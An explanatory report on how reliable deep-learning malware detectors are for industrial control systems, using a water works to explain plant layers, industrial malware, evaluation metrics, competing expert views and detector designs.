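# Deep-learning malware detection for industrial devices: how reliable it is outside the laboratory

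## Industrial devices, the malware that reaches them, and how a detector is scored

Deep-learning malware detection uses neural networks, trained on large collections of examples, to tell malicious software from harmless software. *Deep Learning Based XIoT Malware Analysis* (Darwish, Abdelsalam and Khorsandroo, 2024) surveys work from 2017 to 2024 that applies this method to connected devices in homes, hospitals, vehicles and industry. These detectors often score above 95% in published tests. To interpret such a score, a plant manager needs to know what it measures and what data produced it.

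### A water works, from the pump upwards

Operational technology (OT) covers the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, while information technology (IT) handles documents, email and accounts. In a town's water works, for example, a pump sends treated water to a storage tank that feeds the mains. A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, runs a stored program and sets its outputs. When the level drops below a set point, the PLC starts the pump. The sensor, controller and pump together form a control loop. According to the 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards agency, the cycle times of such loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

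Besides controlling pumps, PLCs do several other jobs. *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists adjusting chemical doses to match the flow, gathering data for monthly compliance reports and raising critical alarms.

Operators monitor the process on a screen, the human-machine interface, which displays levels and alarms and lets them change set points. Engineers use a separate machine, the engineering workstation, to write the controller's program and load it. This is usually a Windows PC with the PLC maker's programming software on it. Anyone who takes over that workstation can therefore change what the pumps do without physical access to them.

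Some plants also have a safety instrumented system, a separate controller with its own sensors and valves or switches that brings the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a fixed limit. On the chlorine line, it might shut the dosing valve when the concentration climbs too high, whatever the PLC is commanding. NIST describes these systems as typical of chemical, refinery and nuclear processes, so a real water works may well have none and use simpler cut-outs instead. Engineers traditionally kept the safety system physically separate from everything else. Some modern designs let it communicate with the ordinary controllers, which is convenient but may also give malware on the control network a path to the plant's last automatic protection.

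Engineers usually draw such a plant as a stack of layers called the Purdue model. The table shows where the water works fits in the version from CISA's 2025 guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

| Level | What sits there | In the water works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Tank level sensor, chlorine probe, pump motor |
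| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC that runs the pump |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operator screen, engineering workstation |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | The database that stores past readings |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Billing, email, management reports |

The industrial Internet of Things (IIoT), meaning networked sensors, controllers and gateways in factories, utilities and other plants, adds connections that cut across the layers. A gateway links a cluster of field devices to wider networks and usually has more memory and computing power than they do. Other connections may be undocumented. In an alert to water utilities, CISA (2026) warned of cellular modems that operators, vendors or integrators had installed and that may not appear in any documentation. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that more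 than 100 internet-exposed water systems were under attack in July, most often through a PLC connected directly to such a modem. That connection puts a level 1 device on the public internet, and a detector on the business network or the site server could not monitor the traffic reaching it.

### Why plants do not treat these machines like office computers

An office computer lasts three to five years, while NIST puts the usual life of OT components at 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer. A controller can therefore easily still be in use after the security assumptions made when it was chosen no longer hold.

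Patches for industrial devices arrive slowly, if at all. Both the vendor and the plant have to test an update before anyone installs it, the plant may have to revalidate the system afterwards, and the owner must schedule the outage days or weeks ahead. Some machines run operating systems that no longer receive fixes. *Launched* (2026), a summary of the annual review by the industrial-security company Dragos, reports that a quarter of the previous year's advisories offered neither a patch nor any other mitigation. Much of the appeal of detection is that it can alert a plant to an attack through a vulnerability the plant cannot fix for months.

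The same conditions make detection awkward to install. A PLC that finishes its cycle late may close a valve late, so engineers dislike anything that adds delay or makes it vary. Manufacturers size a controller's memory for the process it runs, and NIST warns that there may be no room for added security functions. Even where there is room, a plant that installs third-party software without the vendor's approval can lose the vendor's support.

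OT also has different priorities. NIST ranks integrity and availability ahead of confidentiality in OT, places safety above all three, and rules out any security measure that impairs safety. This changes the consequences of a detector's mistakes. Quarantining a harmless program on an office laptop wastes somebody's afternoon. Quarantining the display software at the water works leaves the operators unable to monitor the tank while the pumps keep running.

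### Botnets, ransomware and the rare purpose-built weapon

Most malware found in industrial plants does not target pumps or valves. Cameras, video recorders, routers and many gateways run Linux, and much of the malware for such devices recruits them into botnets, networks of hijacked machines that an attacker controls together, typically to flood a target with traffic. The best-known families, or groups of programs with shared code, are Mirai and Gafgyt. Carrillo-Mondéjar, Suarez-Tangil and Costin, in *Exploring Shifting Patterns in Recent IoT Malware*, analysed Linux malware from 2021 to 2023 and found that these two were still the most prominent, with many variants. They also found malware writers adding new ways to break in and adapting Windows families to Linux. Variants continue to appear, including Nexcorium, which was hijacking video recorders in April 2026, according to Viakoo's *Daily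 OT Security News* (2026). It installs itself so that it survives a restart, then deletes its original file.

At the water works, a botnet program would most likely infect the gateway or a security camera. Its author has no interest in the chlorine dose, but the infection can still use up the gateway's processor time and bandwidth, and it shows that an outsider has found a way in.

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, while a wiper destroys them. Both mostly strike Windows machines, which plants use for operator screens, engineering workstations and servers. Dragos counted 119 ransomware groups that hit 3,300 industrial organisations in 2025, up from 80 groups the year before. Many of those attacks may never have left the business network, but Dragos thinks the true number is much higher, because companies log an attack on a Windows server that hosts plant software as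 an "IT incident". Its responders found significant disruption to operations in every OT ransomware case they handled that year, though a company probably calls them in only once something has stopped. Even if the pumps still work, production often halts because operators can no longer see them or send them commands, as happened when a variant of the WannaCry ransomware hit the chipmaker TSMC in 2018.

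Few malware programs are written to manipulate industrial equipment. *Understanding ICS Malware* (Wylie, 2025), a paper from Dragos, sets three conditions for calling software industrial control system (ICS) malware. The software must be able to work with industrial devices, networks or software, for instance by using PLC protocols, it must be designed to do harm, and it must work well enough to cause that harm. Windows ransomware in a control room fails the first condition, a security tester's toolkit fails the second, and broken code fails the third. By June 2025 Wylie had identified nine programs that met all three: Stuxnet, Havex, BlackEnergy2, CRASHOVERRIDE, TRISIS, Industroyer2, PIPEDREAM, Fuxnet and FrostyGoop. TRISIS attacked a safety instrumented system, and FrostyGoop was used in an attack that cut off heating to hundreds of apartment buildings in Ukraine.

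Failed attempts are far more common. In 2026 researchers found ZionSiphon, malware that its author had aimed at Israeli desalination plants. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* describes it as a poor attempt to produce such malware with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and notes that it contains process names and file paths that do not exist. Dragos' analysts regularly find tools for attacking industrial systems in malware collections, and many of these tools do not work.

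Nine working examples of industrial malware in fifteen years are far too few to train a neural network on, so detectors learn mostly from botnet code, Windows malware or simulated attacks. This is true even in papers with "industrial" in the title.

Some attacks involve no malware, so a file scanner has no file to scan. In July 2026, intruders locked water utilities in several US states out of their own PLCs by changing passwords and network addresses, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The FrostyGoop attackers did use a program, but they ran it on their own machines and sent commands straight to the heating controllers, according to SANS, a security training organisation. Scanning the victim's computers would have been little help. The commands did cross the network, which is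 why some detectors examine traffic instead of files. Test results for one kind of detector are little guide to how well the other kind works.

### Signatures and learned detectors

Signatures are the older way to recognise malware. An analyst takes a distinctive pattern from a sample, such as a string of bytes or a digital fingerprint of the whole file, and sends it to every scanner, which checks files against its list of patterns. Matches are quick to find, and they are easy to explain because they point to a known program. A well-chosen pattern also rarely matches anything harmless. But nobody can write a signature without a sample. According to SANS, antivirus vendors did not detect FrostyGoop as malicious when it was discovered. Small changes to a file can also defeat a signature. A fingerprint of the whole file stops matching once an attacker alters a single byte.

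A learned detector replaces the list with a rule fitted to examples. Engineers start with files or traffic records that someone has labelled malicious or benign. They turn each example into numbers, such as its raw bytes, its sequence of processor instructions, or the sizes and timing of network packets. Training then gradually adjusts the model's internal values until malicious examples tend to receive high scores and benign ones low scores. In deep learning, the network also learns which combinations of those numbers matter, whereas older methods relied on a human expert to choose them.

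Once in use, the detector gives each new input *x* a score *s*(*x*), commonly between 0 and 1, and flags the input if the score reaches a threshold *t*. If *t* is 0.5, the detector flags a file that scores 0.83 but not one that scores 0.31. The first file ranks higher on the model's scale, but its score does not necessarily mean that it has an 83% chance of being malicious.

Learned detectors are attractive because no one needs to have seen the exact file before. A new Mirai variant that keeps much of the old code may well score high even when no signature matches it. A program unlike anything in the training data could get any score. It may also be hard to find out why a learned detector gave a particular score, a problem that signatures mostly avoid. CISA's guidance on AI in OT lists this among the risks because it makes errors harder to diagnose and correct.

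Malware labels are less certain than they seem, particularly in a plant. Wylie treats identifying industrial malware as an intelligence judgement that rests partly on who built a tool and why. Intruders often use PsExec, a standard Windows administration tool, but it is not malware because its makers designed it for system administrators. Likewise, the legitimate software on the engineering workstation loads new programs into PLCs, as purpose-built malware might, so the two can share most of their behaviour and carry opposite labels. A model that learned to treat any change to a PLC's program as malicious would raise an alarm every time the water works' own engineers updated one.

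### Scoring a detector on 1,000 files

Suppose the water works tries a detector on 1,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. The figures here are invented for the arithmetic.

| | Detector flags the file | Detector passes the file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Benign | 10 (false alarms) | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

A miss, or false negative, is malware that the detector passes as benign. A false alarm, or false positive, is something benign that it flags. Recall is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious. If a test includes 100 malicious files and the detector flags 90 files, 80 of them malicious, its recall is 80% and its precision is about 89%. Recall matters most to someone worried about infections getting through, while precision matters to whoever investigates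 the alarms.

F1 combines the two into one number from 0 to 1, using the harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.89 × 0.80 ÷ (0.89 + 0.80) ≈ 0.84

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so it is hard to get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them. A detector that flagged all 1,000 files would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but the F1 is only 0.18.

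Papers also report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. In the table, accuracy is (80 + 890) ÷ 1,000, or 97%, even though the detector misses one malicious file in five. A program that flagged nothing would reach 90% on the same files.

Moving the threshold changes all of these figures without changing the model. If the engineers lower it so that the detector flags 95 of the malicious files and 60 of the benign ones, recall rises to 95%, but precision drops to 61%, F1 to about 0.75 and accuracy to 93.5%. Three of the four measures are worse, but the detector now misses 5 malicious files instead of 20. A water works that fears a miss far more than an hour wasted on a false alarm might reasonably prefer the lower threshold.

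Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of examined items that are malicious, which test sets rarely get right. The base rate in the table is 10%. If only one of the 1,000 files were malicious, which is still a high rate for a quiet plant, the detector at its original threshold would have an 80% chance of catching it. It would also raise false alarms on about 1.1% of the benign files, or about eleven. Averaged over many such batches, precision would be about 7%. Recall would stay at 80% because it is calculated only from the malicious files.

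A detector's score also depends on what the test counts as one item. Tests of detectors that watch traffic usually count connections, and some infections make far more connections than others. For example, a test set might contain 10,000 malicious connections, of which 9,990 come from a botnet program scanning for new victims and 10 carry forged commands to a PLC at a water plant. A detector that catches all the scanning and none of the commands has a recall of 99.9%, even though it misses the connections that matter to the people who drink the water.

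These figures describe one batch of data at one time. Concept drift is change over time in the data, or in what marks malware, that makes a trained detector less accurate. Attackers cause some of it by rewriting their code, and the plant causes some too. According to CISA's guidance, changes to a production process can affect a model's performance. If the water works replaces its PLCs or updates its engineering software, harmless files and traffic may no longer resemble anything labelled benign in the training data.

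## Three views on whether a plant should rely on a learned detector

Three groups of specialists give plant managers different advice on how much to rely on a learned detector. Many designers of detectors would install one, because they think signatures can no longer keep up with new malware. Researchers who study how people test security tools accept that learning may work, but they distrust most of the published scores. Engineers who protect industrial sites would rather rely on fixed controls, such as a list of permitted programs, and use a detector only to raise alarms. The groups overlap, and some papers support more than one view.

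### Designers of detectors: signatures cannot keep up

The testing company AV-Test counts roughly 450,000 new malware variants a day, according to *A Structured State Space Sequence Model for Multi-Class Classification of Malware* (2026). An analyst needs a sample of malware before writing a signature for it. The same paper cites a 2025 report by the security company SonicWall, which found attackers using public exploit code (ready-made programs for breaking in through a known flaw) within 48 hours of its release. A waterworks that needs weeks to arrange an outage cannot patch that fast. Darwish and colleagues conclude that signatures and hand-written rules of thumb are becoming less effective against new types of IoT malware. They favour deep learning partly because it spares analysts much of the work of finding telling patterns by hand.

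Plants have a further reason to want a detector that needs few updates. Stouffer, Pease and colleagues (2023), in *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, the NIST handbook for the field, warn that signature updates and manual scans can use enough processor time to disrupt time-critical control. They advise engineers to test antivirus software on an offline machine where possible, and to update it when the process does not need the computer. Signature lists in plants will therefore often be older than those in offices. This delay matters less if a learned detector trained on last year's Mirai variants can recognise next month's.

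Some neural networks are also now small enough to run on industrial equipment, which answers an old objection to using them there. Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection*, combined a small neural network with a decision tree to detect floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a network. The tree applies a chain of at most five threshold tests that an operator can read. On a Siemens industrial gateway, the detector took 2.9 milliseconds per decision and used 31 megabytes of memory.

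In *Ti-iLSTM*, Joshi, Zahid and colleagues (2026) present a network small enough for PLC-class hardware in water treatment. It is meant to detect manipulation that leaves each individual reading plausible. For example, an intruder might forge the tank level so that it hardly moves even though the pump is running and the valve is open. Each value is within its normal range, so a simple threshold alarm does not go off, but the combination makes no physical sense. The network can detect such mismatches between cause and effect because it looks at ten variables over ten consecutive readings.

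Others want detection on the device because malware keeps changing. *LoRA-based Parameter-Efficient LLMs for Continuous Learning in Edge-based Malware Detection*, a 2026 paper, proposes small language models that run on local devices and learn new information over time. Gwanggil Jeon of Incheon National University led a team whose system turns the bytes of a malware file into a greyscale image and classifies it, with 97% accuracy on a benchmark. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Develop AI-powered Malware Classification for 5G-enabled IIoT*, Jeon presents the system as a way for industry to keep untrustworthy devices off its networks.

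The variant count is weaker evidence than it seems, because it goes up whenever a criminal repackages an old program, and one well-chosen pattern may still match many of the copies. Antivirus companies have added machine learning to their products, so a plant that buys an ordinary scanner may already own a learned detector of some kind.

A more serious reply depends on what "new" means. A Mirai variant is new because nobody has seen that exact file, whereas FrostyGoop attacked in an unfamiliar way. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested both kinds of novelty. The original plan was to use slightly altered versions of known attacks as a stand-in for unseen ones, with a few truly unseen families added as a sanity check. The check failed, and that failure became the subject of the paper.

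Zaro trained four detectors on a corrected public dataset of office-type network traffic and set each threshold so that about 1% of benign connections would raise an alarm. The detectors still caught between 90.9% and 99.7% of attacks after their traffic measurements were altered, though such changes are only a rough model of what malware writers do. Zaro then left each family of attacks out of the training data in turn and tested the detectors on that family. Average detection fell to 76.2% for a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), 40.2% for another tree-based method, and 25.8% and 22.8% for the two neural networks. The experiment suggests that the designers are right about variants but have a much weaker case on new kinds of attack.

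That would still leave many uses for learned detectors, since botnets and ransomware make up most of the malware that plants meet, and new variants of both keep appearing. A designer could add that a signature written for known malware would usually catch nothing from an unseen family, so detecting even 23% is a gain, provided somebody has time to check the false alarms. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a site with 50,000 benign connections a day would get about 500 false alarms daily.

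### Researchers on evaluation: good scores, wrong test

The classic statement of this position is *Outside the Closed World* (2010), by the network-monitoring specialists Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson. Researchers had spent years using machine learning to find intrusions in network traffic, yet hardly anyone ran such a system in practice. Machine learning had meanwhile done well at recommending products, reading printed text and filtering spam. Sommer and Paxson set out to explain why intrusion detection was harder.

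"Outside the Closed World" starts from the point that machine learning is good at finding things similar to those it has already seen. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, and a new spam message usually resembles an old one. A system meant to discover unknown attacks has no examples of them, so it learns what normal traffic looks like and treats everything else as suspect. This works only if the training data cover everything normal. That condition is the "closed world" of the title, and real networks don't meet it.

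Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection than in many other uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, and a spell-checker can correct letters that a text-recognition program misreads. A false alarm from an intrusion detector takes up an analyst's time, and a single missed attack can do serious damage. Because attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones.

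The third step is that the volume of normal traffic, the length of connections and the mix of applications can all vary enormously within short periods, so strange but harmless events happen all the time. Together, the steps mean that a detector has to find unfamiliar attacks in data full of harmless unfamiliar events, with very little room for error. Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that an alarm meaning "this is unusual" leaves the operator to work out whether it matters. They advised people using machine learning to choose a narrow, well-defined threat and find out what the detector is actually responding to.

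The third step of Sommer and Paxson's argument is weaker at a water works, because sensors report on a fixed schedule and, according to Stouffer and colleagues, OT traffic is more repeatable and predictable than office traffic. This regularity is probably the designers' best answer to the argument. The second step is stronger there, because a wrong response can leave operators unable to see the process. Two groups of researchers have since tested the first step on industrial data.

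Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security*, took industrial detectors with published detection rates above 99% and retrained them with one type of attack left out. Detection rates for some of the omitted types fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%. This weakness did not show up in the usual test, which shuffles all the data before splitting them, so every type of attack appears in both training and testing.

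Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, asked how many attack examples a detector needs. They used recordings from a miniature gas pipeline whose devices communicate through Modbus, a common PLC protocol. A random forest trained on about 48,000 malicious packets reached a recall of 0.987, but with 5,000 its recall dropped to about 0.44. Precision barely changed, so the detector's alarms looked as trustworthy as before even though it missed more than half of the attacks.

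Two attack types help explain the result. One used a Modbus command that never occurs in normal operation, and the random forest learned to spot it from about three examples. The other forged sensor readings, and recall kept rising as the researchers added examples, which they take as a sign that the model was memorising cases instead of learning what the attacks had in common. Neither study's main results concern malware files, and Wolsing and colleagues tested older learning methods, not deep networks. However, Zaro's two neural networks did worse on unseen families than the tree-based methods, so there is little reason to expect that using deep networks would solve the problem on its own.

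In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) argued that two testing habits had inflated the published F1 scores of Android malware detectors, which were as high as 0.99. One is to test on an unrealistic mix of malicious and harmless apps. The other is to ignore dates, so that a model may train on apps from 2018 and be tested on malware from 2015. Training on one later variant can help a model recognise many earlier members of the same malware family. In an extended *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work on 259,230 Android apps and found that performance could fall by up to 50% once they corrected both problems.

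In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) drew up a list of ten common pitfalls and checked 30 papers from the leading security conferences for them. Every paper had at least three. In 90% of the papers, the data were at least partly unrepresentative of the real problem, and in 73% the model had some access to information it would not have in use. More than half tested their system only in the laboratory.

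In one of their own experiments, Arp and colleagues found that a Google Play web address was among the strongest signs that an app was harmless. The harmless apps came from Google Play and the malicious ones from Chinese app stores, so the model had partly learned to identify which store an app came from. Arp and colleagues also sent their findings to the papers' authors. All 49 who replied accepted that their own paper might suffer from at least one pitfall, and 92% agreed that laboratory-only tests were common.

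The designers can reasonably reply that an inflated score leaves a detector's performance in the field unknown, but doesn't show that it is poor. The critics' evidence comes from phone apps, office-type traffic and a model pipeline, so it has the same gap between laboratory and plant. Kan and colleagues also found that regular retuning recovers a good deal of the lost performance. A manager must still protect the plant with something, and few people have measured how often a firewall or a signature scanner fails at a working water utility. It seems unfair to demand field data only for learned detectors.

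Some designers have adopted the critics' methods, even though this weakened their own headline results. Alemayehu and colleagues audited the three public datasets they used and found that one was full of duplicate records. When they held back a day of mostly unseen attack families for testing, the neural half of their detector no longer helped, and the detector's performance came entirely from its small decision tree. On two of the three datasets, a larger decision tree beat the combined system. Their remaining arguments for the combined system are that its rules are short enough to read and that it fits on the gateway. Arp and colleagues ask for this kind of comparison, both with simple models and with methods that involve no learning.

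### OT security engineers: list what belongs

Engineers who secure industrial sites list the programs a device should run instead of trying to recognize malware. An office computer runs whatever its user needs that week, but an operator screen at a pumping station may run the same few programs for years, so a complete list is short enough to write down. The plant then does not need to recognize the 450,000 new variants a day, because none of them is on the list.

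An allowlist is a list of the only programs or connections permitted to run. When someone starts a program, allowlisting software can compute a fingerprint of the file and block the program if the fingerprint isn't on the list. Even a small change to a file changes its fingerprint. This makes fingerprints less useful as malware signatures, but it helps an allowlist because a tampered copy of a permitted program no longer matches. Stouffer and colleagues see an opportunity for allowlisting in OT because OT is relatively static, and they note that the US Department of Homeland Security recommends allowlisting.

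Segmentation applies similar thinking to the network. Engineers divide it into zones and set firewalls to allow only the connections the process needs, and only between neighbouring levels. A billing computer at level 4 then has no direct route to the PLC at level 1. Stouffer and colleagues suggest making the rules for outgoing traffic as strict as those for incoming traffic, which many sites don't do.

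Some plants also install a one-way link, hardware that passes data in a single direction. If the water works put one between levels 2 and 3, tank readings could still reach the site database, but no command could come back down through the link. Many PLCs also have a key switch, which Stouffer and colleagues advise leaving in the "Run" position except while an engineer is loading a program.

An independent safety system, where a plant has one, backs up all of this. It responds only to the measurement, so it can work without anyone identifying the malware, and an engineer can test it by simulating a high reading.

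None of these engineers has to reject learned detectors. Stouffer and colleagues list tools for spotting abnormal behaviour among the options for monitoring an OT network. They recommend starting in passive mode, where the tool only observes, and carefully considering the effect of any automatic response before switching it on. They suggest that a tool that blocks traffic by itself may belong at the higher levels of the network, away from the controllers.

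Alemayehu and colleagues place their own detector this way. It receives a copy of the traffic, cannot send anything to a controller and is not part of a safety function. They add that any automatic response to its alerts would need a separate hazard assessment. CISA and its partner agencies also warn that operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss whatever the AI misses.

An allowlist doesn't stop an intruder from misusing permitted programs, though. The PLC maker's programming software has to be on the engineering workstation's list, so an intruder who steals an engineer's password can reprogram the pump controller without running anything forbidden. The July 2026 lockouts at water utilities also relied on ordinary administrative actions. Many field devices cannot run allowlisting software. Where it does run, someone has to update the list whenever a vendor changes a program, and Stouffer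 and colleagues recommend thorough testing before each policy goes live.

Segmentation also has limits. Stouffer and colleagues acknowledge that devices guarding the border between zones don't stop an intruder from moving around inside one. Malware or an intruder can also bypass the border through a forgotten cellular modem or a USB stick. Darwish and colleagues say the WannaCry variant got into TSMC on a USB stick. A safety system covers only the dangers its designers thought of, and an attacker may target the safety system itself, as TRISIS did. Kus and colleagues describe a subtler attack, in which the attacker sends commands that also occur in legitimate traffic, timed so that the process drifts into an unsafe state without any single message breaking a rule.

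This is the best argument for adding a learned detector to fixed controls, but it supports only certain kinds of detector. A file scanner doesn't help against an intruder with stolen passwords, because the intruder's tools are genuine. A detector that watches commands or the physical process is more likely to catch the intruder, and the regularity that makes allowlists practical also helps it. Wolsing and colleagues describe a very simple example called MinMax, which learns from data but which an engineer would probably call an alarm limit. It records the highest and lowest value of each sensor during normal operation, widens that range by a chosen margin and raises an alarm when a reading falls outside it.

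The two approaches are therefore less distinct than the argument makes them seem. Joshi and colleagues labelled their training data with simple rules about how pumps, valves and levels should relate to each other, so their test partly measures how well a neural network reproduces those rules. A sceptical engineer would ask why the PLC should not check the rules directly. The network might detect violations that no written rule covers, but a test against labels from the same rules cannot show this.

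A plant can combine the two. NIST (2022) published a reference design for manufacturers that includes allowlisting, file integrity checks, user authentication and detection of abnormal behaviour. Its engineers tried the design in two laboratory settings, one of them a mock assembly line. A plant that combines the two still has to decide how much to rely on the learned detector. A small utility whose PLCs are still on the public internet would almost certainly gain more from taking them off it than from any detector.

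### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can at least partly settle. The most straightforward one concerns hardware. Designers have shown that a small model can run on a gateway, but it is less clear how much worse a model detects malware when it is made that small, or whether a plant would accept one on a PLC that must also finish its control cycle on time.

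Transfer matters most to anyone who hopes to train one detector and sell it to many sites. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) found that good results on one industrial network did not imply good results on another. OT engineers avoid this problem by writing their lists and firewall rules separately for each site, which is slow and expensive.

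Plants keep their equipment for a long time, and *Benchmarking Machine Learning Models for IoT Malware Detection* (2026) reports that performance fell over time as the malware in a public dataset grew more varied. Retraining can slow the decline, but it needs new examples that someone has correctly labelled as malicious or benign. Wolsing and colleagues needed tens of thousands of attack examples for one model pipeline, and a water works will not attack its own pumps to collect them.

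The harm a missed infection can do depends on what else protects the plant. If an independent safety system will close the chlorine valve anyway, a mediocre detector that catches some infections early is still worth having. Without such a system, a missed infection could harm the people who drink the water, so relying on a doubtful detector is most dangerous at the plants that most need a good one.

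The three groups also rely on different evidence that a detector works. Designers usually offer a benchmark score. Evaluation researchers want the detector trained on older samples and tested on newer ones, with a realistic proportion of malware and with attacks it has not seen. Safety engineers are used to stricter proof, such as raising the chlorine reading past its limit and watching the valve close, but nobody can run the equivalent test on malware that does not exist yet.

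## How the detectors are built and where they can run

A program must convert a file or network connection into numbers before a detector can score it. This conversion determines much of what the detector can catch and what an attacker can hide from it. It also largely determines how much memory and time the detector needs, and so whether it could run on the gateway at the water works or only on a server.

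### Program files drawn as pictures

One method skips analysis and treats the file's bytes as a picture. Each byte is a number from 0 to 255, the usual scale for the brightness of a grey pixel. Software reads the bytes from start to end, lays them out in rows, and resizes the result to, say, 112 by 112 pixels. Code, text and empty padding have different textures in the picture. Variants of one program often look alike because the author changed only part of the file.

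A convolutional neural network then scores the image. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, multiplying the pixels at each position by the weights and adding up the results. A filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 gives 0 over three equally bright pixels and 180 over pixels of brightness 20, 110 and 200, so it responds to edges. Training sets the weights. Each layer of filters works on the output of the previous layer, so later layers respond to larger patterns. Pooling steps between layers keep only the strongest response in each small area.

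The last layer outputs one number per category, and a formula called softmax converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1. If the numbers are 2.0 for "malicious" and 0.4 for "benign", the malicious score is e^2.0 ÷ (e^2.0 + e^0.4), or about 0.83.

Many published systems sort malware into families and have no benign category. *IIoT Malware Detection Using Edge Computing and Deep Learning for Cybersecurity* (2022) is an early example aimed at smart factories. Its network has nine convolutional layers and reached 98.93% accuracy on Malimg, a public set of 9,339 pictures made from Windows malware in 25 families. Because the set contains no harmless files, the score shows how well the network tells families apart, but not how often it would quarantine a plant's legitimate software, such as the operators' displays. The researchers also compared image sizes and training settings on the 30%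 of pictures they had held back, and they describe no separate test set, so the score is probably slightly too high. They ran the network on a laptop processor and did not include the conversion of files into pictures in the experiment.

Converting files into greyscale or colour images is still common. The survey *Feature-Oriented IoT Malware Analysis* (Qian, Miao and colleagues, 2025) lists both types of image among the standard ways to prepare a file.

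Packing is the main way to defeat detectors that treat a program's bytes as an image. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short routine that unpacks it in memory when it starts, so the stored bytes look like noise whatever the program does. *IIoT Malware Detection Using Edge Computing and Deep Learning for Cybersecurity* lists the handling of packed malware as a strength of the image-based approach. That may hold in a collection where each malware family uses its own packer, but a network that recognises the packer will also flag harmless software packed with it.

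The variety of processors in IoT devices also makes detection harder. Office computers mostly share one type, whereas IoT devices use ARM, MIPS, PowerPC and several others, according to *A Survey on Cross-Architectural IoT Malware Threat Hunting* (Durai Raju, Abualhaol and colleagues, 2021). Attackers compile the same source code for each type, and the resulting files have different bytes. Software can convert any of these files into an image without knowing the processor, but the network still needs training examples for each processor type.

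### Instructions read in order

A second design starts from the program's instructions to the processor. A disassembler translates the file's machine code into these instructions. Each has an opcode, which names the operation (move, add, call), and the values the operation works on. Software then replaces each opcode with a list of numbers, or vector, chosen so that opcodes used in similar contexts get similar vectors.

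A recurrent neural network reads the vectors one at a time and keeps a running memory. In the most widely used kind, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the update at each step is

new memory = *f* × old memory + *i* × new information

where the network calculates *f* and *i*, both between 0 and 1, from the current instruction and its own previous output. When *f* is near 1 and *i* near 0, the memory passes through almost unchanged. The network can therefore connect an instruction early in a program with one several hundred steps later. After the last instruction, a final layer turns the output into a score.

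*Malware Identification Method in Industrial Control Systems Based on Opcode2vec and CVAE-GAN* (2024) uses the first half of this design. The method keeps only the opcodes, because malware writers often move functions around or rename things to produce new variants. It represents each of the 266 most informative opcodes as a vector of 266 numbers, forming a square table that a convolutional network can process like an image. Industrial malware is scarce, so the training data also includes artificial samples of every family, produced by a trained generator.

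The method reached 97.30% accuracy and 97.44% recall. Despite the title, the data were 10,868 Windows samples in nine families from a Microsoft competition, which the researchers used because their own dataset was not readily available to the public. The method scored 0.83 percentage points higher than a convolutional network given greyscale images of the same malware, and 0.08 points higher than the team's previous method. The smallest family had 42 samples, eight of them in the test set, so one mistake changed its recall by 12.5 points. Designers have since moved to newer sequence models, including the structured state space model and the small language models in two of the 2026 papers described earlier.

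Packing defeats this design too, since the disassembler finds only the unpacking routine. Some malware also contains code meant to confuse disassemblers. Supporting different processor types is harder here than with picture-based detectors, because each type has its own instruction set. An opcode vector learned from ARM programs has no meaning for MIPS programs, and the plant needs a disassembler for each processor type.

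### Summaries of network connections

Detectors that watch network traffic usually work on flows. A flow is all the traffic between two machines over one connection, which software summarises as a row of numbers such as duration, packet count, bytes in each direction and the gaps between packets. A small fully connected network can score the row. Each unit in the network multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and passes on the total if it is positive.

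This design summarises network traffic, so it works whatever processor the infected device has, but it cannot detect malware that stays off the network. Encryption hides the content of messages but not their size and timing, so a Mirai infection that scans for victims still shows up as hundreds of short connections to unfamiliar addresses. A forged command to the chlorine controller could go unnoticed because it can travel in one connection of ordinary length. Detecting it requires reading the message, which is often possible in a plant because many industrial devices do not encrypt what they send.

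In *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection*, Liu, Cao and Cao (2026) tested a hybrid model in which a convolutional network extracts patterns from the measurements and an LSTM follows them over ten consecutive connections. They used data from IoT-23, a public set of recorded IoT traffic, with 5,000 connections in each of five classes: normal traffic, floods, port scans, messages between infected devices and their controllers, and traffic from the Okiru botnet. The hybrid was right 99.9% of the time, compared with 98.1% for a random forest. Judging by its table of errors, the hybrid passed 8 of 20,000 malicious connections as benign and raised false alarms on 10 of 5,000 benign ones.

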